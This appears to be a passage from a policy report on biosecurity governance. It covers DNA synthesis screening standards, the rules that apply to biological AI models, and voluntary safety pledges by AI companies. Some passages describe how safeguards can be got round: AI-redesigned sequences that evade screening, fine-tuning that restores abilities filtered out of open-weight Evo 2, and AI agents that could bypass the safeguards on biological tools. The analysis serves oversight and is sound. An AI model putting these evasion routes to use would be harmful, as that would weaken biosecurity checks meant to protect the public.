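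These results are encouraging, but the test used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so it shows little about the ones that had escaped. People who build or sell screening tools also co-wrote both studies. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated software is effective against widely used design tools. They also say it would fail against AI that could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones, which current models seem largely unable to do.

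### How ISO writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is the most formal of the bodies that write these standards. It published ISO 20688-2, on synthetic genes and genomes, in March 2024. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening DNA orders. Another part of the series, published in 2020, covers the production and quality control of shorter synthetic sequences.

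Most of ISO 20688-2 covers manufacturing quality, including equipment, raw materials, staff and checks on the finished product. The standard applies to double-stranded DNA shorter than 10 million base pairs. The contents list in ISO (2024) has one clause on biosafety and biosecurity, which includes a section on the screening mechanism and took up about a page of the final draft. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy.

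ISO's members are national standards bodies, which take part through technical committees (ISO/IEC, 2022). DIN, the German standards body, provided the secretariat for the biotechnology committee that handled ISO 20688-2. NIST chairs the American group that advises the committee, according to Hopkins, so it can influence the international standard as well as write its own tests.

An ISO working group drafts a standard, and ISO's member bodies comment and vote on it. A draft of ISO 20688-2 was dated May 2023. The final vote ran from 8 December 2023 to 2 February 2024, and ISO published the standard six weeks later.

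A third part, ISO 20688-3, would cover screening in much more detail. ISO (2026) recorded the proposal on 17 June 2026. The planned scope includes screening by function, minimum lengths, customer checks, benchtop machines and orders that a customer splits between suppliers. The standard would give guidance on carrying out the biosecurity clause of ISO 20688-2 but would not create legal duties or prescribe particular software. It is still a proposal, so it may well not be ready when the American policy comes fully into force in October 2027.

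### How NIST and IBBIS work

NIST can move faster because it writes its own tests. It first sent the developers of six screening tools a set of 200-nucleotide sequences, based on the US health department's recommendations, without the answers. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) report in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* that every tool scored above 95% for sensitivity and 97% for accuracy. When the tools gave different results for a sequence, usually only one differed from the rest, because its developers had defined a sequence of concern differently or used another method. NIST is now preparing a version with 50-nucleotide sequences.

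Outside experts are heavily involved. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* argues that no single organisation could build a good test, since the work needs virologists and protein specialists as well as software engineers. NIST and the engineering biology consortium EBRC held seven workshops on tools and standards. Three partners, IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA, supply the monthly test to DNA companies and send NIST anonymised results.

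Suppliers know when they are taking the monthly test, which is a weakness. The test also does not show what they do after the software flags an order. NIST got some evidence on this in June 2025, when it ordered DNA containing fragments of smallpox and related viruses for its own reference materials. Suppliers followed up with NIST on nine of its twelve orders before sending the DNA. They processed the other three without questions, either because they did not screen, judged the sequences safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

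Only the first of those reasons is clearly a failure, and NIST ordered under its own name. Zakaria and colleagues cite a much less reassuring red-team study. Most of the suppliers tested, including most of those in the gene synthesis consortium, shipped worrying material to a fictitious organisation.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, offers suppliers an open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped to develop it. Zakaria and colleagues, who include an IBBIS author, say that IBBIS was based in Switzerland to avoid appearing aligned with one country's system. IBBIS also runs the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, a voluntary group working towards common definitions and minimum expectations, and handles requests for access to the sensitive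 data from the Microsoft-led follow-up study.

Few people do this work. Tessa Alexanian, for example, spent several years building the Common Mechanism and co-authored the NIST tool comparison, both Microsoft-led studies and the paper on screening by function. In November 2026 she joined Sentinel Bio to lead its DNA security programme, according to Monrad and colleagues. Having so few specialists probably makes it easier to agree on standards, but it also makes it harder to find qualified people to check them independently.

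### Rules in other countries

Hopkins and Zakaria and colleagues both compare national rules. Their accounts reflect the first half of 2026:

| Place | Rule | Who must screen | Enforcement | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | None | In use |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states, and penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
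| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | DNA suppliers, under government approval and oversight | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled in parliament |
| China | No national screening guidance | Nobody | None | Some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

The British guidance resembles the American health department's 2023 advice. It covers customers, sequences, benchtop machines and how to handle suspicious orders, but it is not tied to a funding condition. Neither Hopkins nor Zakaria and colleagues mention a British bill to make screening compulsory. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies for the UK and the EU, which found that the economic case for screening can be favourable even after allowing for the concerns of suppliers and researchers.

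Unlike the November 2026 policy, the European proposal would cover private orders as well as publicly funded ones. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would enforce the rules, so audits could be stricter in some member states than in others.

In New Zealand, DNA screening is part of a much larger bill to reform gene technology law. The bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

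China is the largest DNA market without national screening guidance, according to Hopkins. But BGI and Tsingke Biotech, two of its major suppliers, belong to the gene synthesis consortium and say they screen orders. The companies are reporting on themselves, so their claims have the same weakness as the American self-declarations under the 2024 framework.

### Whether American purchasing rules will spread screening abroad

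Hopkins argues that the United States can spread screening without a treaty. American buyers account for around 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers must meet American requirements to sell to federally funded laboratories. She thinks domestic regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. American rules that refer to ISO standards would also help, because one certificate could then meet several countries' requirements.

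The incentive is probably real for large exporters such as BGI, which lose little by screening because much of their competition already does.

But the estimate of half of all orders seems optimistic for the policy the United States actually has. The market shares come from a market research firm and include purchases by drug companies, many of which use private money. The November policy's checks would reach half the world's orders only if suppliers chose to extend them to private and foreign customers.

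There is also little sign so far that most suppliers screen orders. IBBIS has mapped more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide, and Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of them have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the 69 probably include many of the largest companies, so the share of DNA that is screened could be much higher than the share of suppliers that screen. Even so, a person who wants to avoid screening needs to find only one supplier that does not screen.

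Suppliers that sell only in their own region have little to gain from American approval. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few African countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Wheeler and colleagues thought that other countries would need their own incentives even with the American funding condition.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free, automated screening may allow governments to regulate without putting their own companies at a disadvantage. It also suggests that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention may already oblige member states to require screening if it is free. No country appears to have based a screening law on that reading so far. Zakaria and colleagues add that free software is not enough, because a supplier in a country without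 national rules may have nobody to tell about a suspicious order.

Some people would prefer to begin with basic checks on sequences and customers everywhere and add harder requirements later. They warn that if standards bodies require screening by function from the start, small suppliers may give up on screening altogether. This is a fair concern about the direction of ISO 20688-3 and the American rules, which address problems that many suppliers have not yet reached. But suppliers would soon have to replace a basic check that AI-designed sequences can evade.

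Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Outsiders can currently confirm screening at fewer than 10% of suppliers. If the proposed European law passes unchanged, it could do more to close that gap than the American policy, because it would apply to anyone selling DNA in the EU, regardless of who pays for the research.

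## Rules for AI models trained on biological data

DNA suppliers can check a dangerous sequence only when someone orders it. A biological design model may have produced that sequence much earlier, and very few rules apply to the people who build and release such models.

### Why most AI rules miss these models

Lawmakers often decide which AI models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them, because the most capable language models usually take the most to train. This works badly for biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024 and estimates that the few with enough information took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations to train. The largest of these used about a hundredth of the computing power that would bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act, and the smallest about a billionth.

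President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower computing-power threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025), but the order has since been rescinded. Computing power may be the wrong test even with a lower threshold. Epoch AI thinks progress in this field depends more on good data than on computing power, so a small model trained on the right data could be more worrying than a much larger one.

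Some state AI laws also have a revenue test, which the universities that produce most published biological models would not meet. Developers are also spread across 76 countries, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026). Export controls on AI chips do little to restrict these tools, because many need only modest hardware.

Epoch AI found that developers had publicly released the code for running 58% of the biological AI models it examined, the training data for 46% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an interface that the developer controls. About one in five models was adapted from an existing one, most often from the ESM-2 family of protein models.

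### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI found safeguards on 3.2% of the models it surveyed, close to the 3% found in a smaller, earlier survey. The 3.2% includes the leading general-purpose language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other models, only 1.4%, or about 17, have them.

Epoch AI used language models to search published papers for safeguards, then checked by hand every one they found. It could therefore have missed safeguards that a paper did not describe, and it did not assess whether the safeguards work.

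Many biological models have little to do with pathogens, so a low figure is not alarming in itself. The number of risky models that are unprotected matters more. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, addressed this in their Global Risk Index. They collected 1,131 tools, chose 57 of the most advanced and scored them on how useful they would be for misuse and how mature and available they were.

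RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 were "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the red tools (at least eight) are open source, so most of them are already public.

Such an index goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so RAND is building an observatory that will assess new tools continuously. It will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own model's risk, though RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

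### The protein designers' commitments

The scientists who build these models have written some rules for themselves. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety. According to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, attendees included computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and White House officials. Discussions at the summit and afterwards led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*, a statement dated 8 March 2024.

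More than 100 senior scientists signed at first, and 186 had signed by 24 April 2025. They include the Nobel laureates David Baker, who directs the institute, and Frances Arnold. Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, according to GeekWire, but two appear on the 2025 list. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says that a signature does not imply endorsement by the scientist's institution.

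The statement contains ten voluntary commitments. The third is the most concrete: signatories will buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate that they follow industry-standard screening practices. Signatories also promise to help improve screening, evaluate their own software continuously, review risks at regular secure meetings and report concerning research practices. The other commitments are broader, such as doing research that benefits society and helping to respond to outbreaks.

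The statement makes openness the default for releasing models. Signatories should limit access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", but should never overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. Each signatory implements the commitments in the way "appropriate for them", and the statement names no outside body to check compliance. The promise about DNA would be the easiest to verify, because laboratories keep purchase records. It is much more a matter of judgement whether a scientist has evaluated a model carefully enough.

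Some follow-through on the commitments is visible. Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, held a public event and a workshop with partners in January 2025 (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* report then recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders. Two signatories, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, were among the Microsoft researchers who tested DNA screening against AI-redesigned proteins, which is the kind of work the fourth commitment calls for. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute also signed, and the institute assessed Evo 2's risks before releasing it.

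These scientists might have done the same without the statement. Epoch AI's survey covers models released at least six months after the statement appeared, and only 2.5% of them had a documented risk assessment. More than half of the assessed models were general-purpose language models. The survey suggests that assessing biological models before release has not become normal practice, but it cannot measure adherence directly because it does not show which models came from signatories.

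### Leaving data out of training

Since most biological design models cannot refuse a written request, some developers try to stop them from learning dangerous abilities. The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of its training data. EvolutionaryScale left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

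*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out viral data made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, and that Evo 2 performed poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. Legitimate vaccine researchers also lose the use of these abilities.

The effect may not last once the weights are public. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and its predictions about human viruses improved. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) therefore tests Evo 2 both before and after further training. That seems sensible, because a test of the released version alone shows only what the model can do for someone who leaves it unchanged.

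*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem but describes strict filtering of the training data as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safety measures that developers add after the main training. In Epoch AI's survey, 65% of the biological models with safeguards used these later measures and 35% filtered their data, so the more common safeguard is probably the easier one to remove from an open-weight model.

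### Grading biological data by risk

A developer can leave out dangerous data, but anyone who can download it can put it back. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the data itself. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which depend on what an AI model could learn from the data:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below; this is the vast majority of biological data |
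| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | How a virus from a family that could cause a human pandemic might become worse than known natural strains |

Level 0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten as the level rises. For the highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", where they run their code on the data and take away only results that have passed a risk check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has shown that they can handle large AI training runs.

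The proposal covers newly created data, so it would not withdraw data that is already public. It also assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability, and in particular that laboratory measurements of what viruses do matter more than their sequences alone. The proposal acknowledges that several existing models predict how well viruses will spread or survive from sequences alone. If models can generally do this, the proposal's levels would need revision.

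More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on early rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) also argued for such controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. The Congressional Research Service lists a Senate bill, S. 4069, that would direct NIST to develop standards for making biological datasets ready for AI. Such standards are compatible with data controls, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect that grading data would also help to standardise it.

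### When a computer design comes under the July 2026 policy

The main American rule on dangerous biological research, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), applies mostly to laboratory work. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one is based on the possible consequences of the research.

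A vaccine group at an American university might use a design model to propose changes to a virus. The policy does not prohibit the group from running the model or developing new software for it. If the group then seeks a federal grant to make one of the designs, the policy applies, and the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work could have serious consequences for society through any of seven outcomes, such as making the virus more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

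If the work could become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist and a university review committee must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to prevent that. An independent body serving all federal funding agencies reviews the project and makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. If work already under way turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funding agency and the university within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates these rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

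Computational work is exempt largely because of how the policy defines its terms. Dangerous gain-of-function research is research "with a biological agent", and the policy defines an agent as a physical organism, material or toxin, so a sequence on a computer does not count. There is also a practical reason to wait until someone plans to make a design because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, a design from an AI model may not be viable, and someone has to make and test it to find out.

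The exemption does not cover work with entities of concern. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a modelling project in a country of concern would be ineligible for federal funding even if it involved no physical work with pathogens. Institutions must also avoid publicly releasing information that compromises national security, but it is unclear whether this requirement could apply to a model's weights.

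Under this approach, a scientist can publish a dangerous design, or a model that makes such designs, before any review. Someone with private funding could then do the laboratory work. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages others to adopt similar oversight. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

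The policy gave institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. It also directed the White House science office to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

### Access controls and open science

Many biosecurity researchers, including Chan and colleagues, want developers to control who can use the riskiest models. One way is to run a model on a secure server and require users to log in. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public record of developers' precautions, lists both measures for AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

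Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a more general system for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in January 2026. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes how access would depend on a tool's risk. A low-risk tool could remain open, while users of a high-risk one would have to show a legitimate purpose. A RAND report in August 2026 also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

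The best argument for these controls is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer who restricts a model and later finds it harmless can still release it, having lost only some time. The controls could also be narrow, since the Global Risk Index rated only 13 of its 57 advanced tools red, and nearly all biological data would stay at level 0.

Supporters of openness point out that laboratories build on each other's models, and that reviewers can check a result properly only if they can run the software behind it. A university group that releases a free tool may have nobody to vet those who request it. Vetting could also favour researchers at well-known institutions in rich countries, whereas the protein designers' statement calls for wider international participation. Delays during an outbreak could lead to deaths, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions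 on data about the pathogen responsible.

Supporters of openness also have the alternative of relying on checks at DNA synthesis, as the protein designers' statement suggests. When the statement came out, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, called more bluntly for regulating "the protein synthesis machines and firmware, not the AI research itself", in a post that DailyAI reproduced.

This argument is weakened because screening is far from universal, and AI-redesigned sequences are among the hardest to catch. Access controls have gaps as well. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, warns that general-purpose AI agents could replicate or get around the safeguards on biological tools. Access controls also can't do much about red tools that are already public.

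If tests show that a new model is risky, restricting access to it at first seems worth the drawbacks. The protein designers accept this in principle in their own statement. It is harder to agree on who should decide whether a model is risky. At present the developer usually decides, though it may have a paper to publish and, in most countries, has no legal duty to ask anyone else.

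## Voluntary pledges by AI companies to governments

Companies that build general-purpose language models largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe to release. Since 2023, governments have asked them to commit publicly to how they will make that decision. Most leading developers have signed at least one such pledge. The main pledges differ in how they cover weapons and in whether anyone checks that companies comply.

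### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. The first was to red-team their models, which means having people try to make a model do something harmful. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the commitments, says this testing will give significant attention to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks" but does not mention nuclear weapons. The risks to be tested include ways a model could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use".

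The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They agreed to publish a report on each major new model, including the results of dangerous-capability tests when they could responsibly disclose them.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model that the promises didn't cover. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), extended the promises to any model more powerful than the company's own best. But it also narrowed them, requiring companies to consider weapons risks only "where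 relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for a company like Adobe, which mostly makes design software, though it leaves each company to judge what is relevant.

The White House did not set up any way to monitor the commitments. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

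Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the 16 companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items worded as the White House had written them. The items include whether a company red-teams its models internally and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team discussed the scores on which the two disagreed, roughly one in four.

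The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple had the lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because it scores Palantir at zero in its text and at 100% in its table. Either way, most companies scored zero. The next weakest areas were rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%), red-teaming (35%) and using AI to address society's greatest challenges (35%).

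The item most relevant to weapons gives a point to companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point. The other 14 may still have tested for biological or chemical risks, because missing any other risk on the list also meant scoring zero. Those other risks include cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, control of physical systems, and social harms such as bias. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

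Scoring companies on what they publish can be unfair. A zero means only that the researchers found no good evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to disclose anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. A company can earn a point by describing a practice that no outsider has confirmed. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which raised the average.

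The scores also cannot show whether signing changed what a company did. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the September group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the first group's higher scores reflect those existing practices more than any effect of the commitments.

They recommend that future pledges specify what would count as keeping them and let the public verify whether companies have done so, for instance through a progress report after six months. They cite as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments and what it has done to meet them.

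### The G7 code and its public reports

The G7 wrote the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The code has the fullest wording on weapons of any of these pledges. It covers "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" and repeats the White House's phrase about lowering barriers to entry almost word for word, adding "including for non-state actors", such as terrorist groups. Under the code, developers should pay attention to these risks "as appropriate" when they test their models.

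Any organisation can endorse the code, including a university or a public body, and it did not come with a fixed list of signatories. The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring the code and gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The reporting scheme began in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

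By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and Google was among the first 19 organisations to report, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. A Korean preparatory school also reported twice. The list had no entries under the names Meta, Nvidia or xAI. By May 2026, more than 50 organisations, including the French developer Mistral AI, had pledged to report under a simpler version of the scheme (OECD, 2026), but the list had no report from Mistral six months later.

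Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first.

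The reports are still useful because it is easier to catch a company breaking a pledge if it has publicly described how it tests its models.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the third pledge at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company deals with "severe risks" from its most advanced models.

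The text, in AGORA's copy of the commitments (2024), describes what a company should do:

1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, with advice from its home government where appropriate.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

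The last promise is stronger than anything in the White House commitments, but the text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The companies did agree that their thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments have joined, which would presumably include the weapons treaties. In a separate statement at the summit, 27 countries and the EU listed helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons as an example of a severe risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. China did not join that statement.

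Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

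### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps track of the frameworks. It covered three in August 2024, and the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) added another nine. Twelve of the 20 signatories had therefore published one by about a month after the deadline. The total was still 12 in METR's December 2025 edition:

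| What the company published | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 12 |
| A related document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Neither | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document really fits the Seoul description. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, and so reports that eight of the 20 companies had not honoured their commitment.

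The Seoul commitments did not prompt all 12 frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before the summit. But nine appeared between August 2024 and March 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. The commitments do not mention weapons, but this seems to have made little difference, since all the frameworks but Cohere's cover biological weapons in some form.

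It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found the wording so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company would decide or establish whether it has kept a commitment. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the current median.

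An outside reviewer with access to a company's internal records could settle some of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews. Under the Seoul text, companies agree only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their adherence.

### The Chinese industry commitments

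Seventeen Chinese developers made their own AI Safety Commitments in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, as the source of the text and treats the commitments as similar to those made at Seoul. METR's list of resources includes an article from the Carnegie think tank on how closely the two sets of commitments match. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not sign at Seoul.

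These comparisons don't show how specifically the Chinese commitments address biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or whether anyone checks compliance. None of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) had published a framework by November 2025.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

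The accord is a single page, which the White House presented as a joint commitment with the companies. It calls for four layers of control at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
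3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord names biological and chemical risks but not nuclear or radiological ones, though the phrase "areas like" allows a company to include them.

The auditor has the narrow task of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A filter that blocks only the most obvious requests for help with a pathogen could therefore pass the audit if it works as the company designed it, even though a biosecurity expert would consider it far too weak. A good auditor might point out the weakness, but the accord does not clearly require it.

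The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors, who will report to the board committee, so outsiders may not see what they find. The 2023 commitments had no external auditor, but companies promised to publish safety evaluations. The best arrangement would combine external auditors with published evaluations.

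The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce a more demanding test for auditors.

The government's follow-up has so far been mostly organisational. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by senior officials, to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

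### Whether pledges lead to laws

One argument for voluntary pledges is that they establish what people expect of AI companies, and legislators then write those expectations into law. The texts give this some support. The G7 reused the White House's sentence on weapons, and the Seoul commitments repeat nearly the whole White House list as "current best practices". California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI builds on such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe this as a growing pattern in legislation.

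Some companies had written frameworks before any government asked for them. Legislators were partly adopting what leading developers already did, which probably made the rules easier to accept. It also gave the companies a lot of influence over what the law would require of them.

A voluntary pledge can delay a law if politicians treat it as a substitute. In 2023 the White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, but more than three years later Congress has still not passed a general law on AI safety. The 2026 accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

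### Whether pledges survive competition

The competitive pressure that the Belfer Center saw on company safety frameworks also applies to pledges, and governments had an early sign that companies might not keep them. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

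The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, ranked Anthropic first and Mistral AI last. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. All four had signed at Seoul, so a signature is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes safety. xAI signed the White House accord about two months after its failing grade.

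None of this proves that competition was to blame. Mistral AI and the three Chinese signatories had not published a framework by the end of 2025, which is different from publishing one and then abandoning it under pressure. They may have lacked the staff or never considered it a priority. The 2023 commitments, however, outlasted the Biden administration, which had obtained them. Wang and colleagues point out that the Trump administration's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them.

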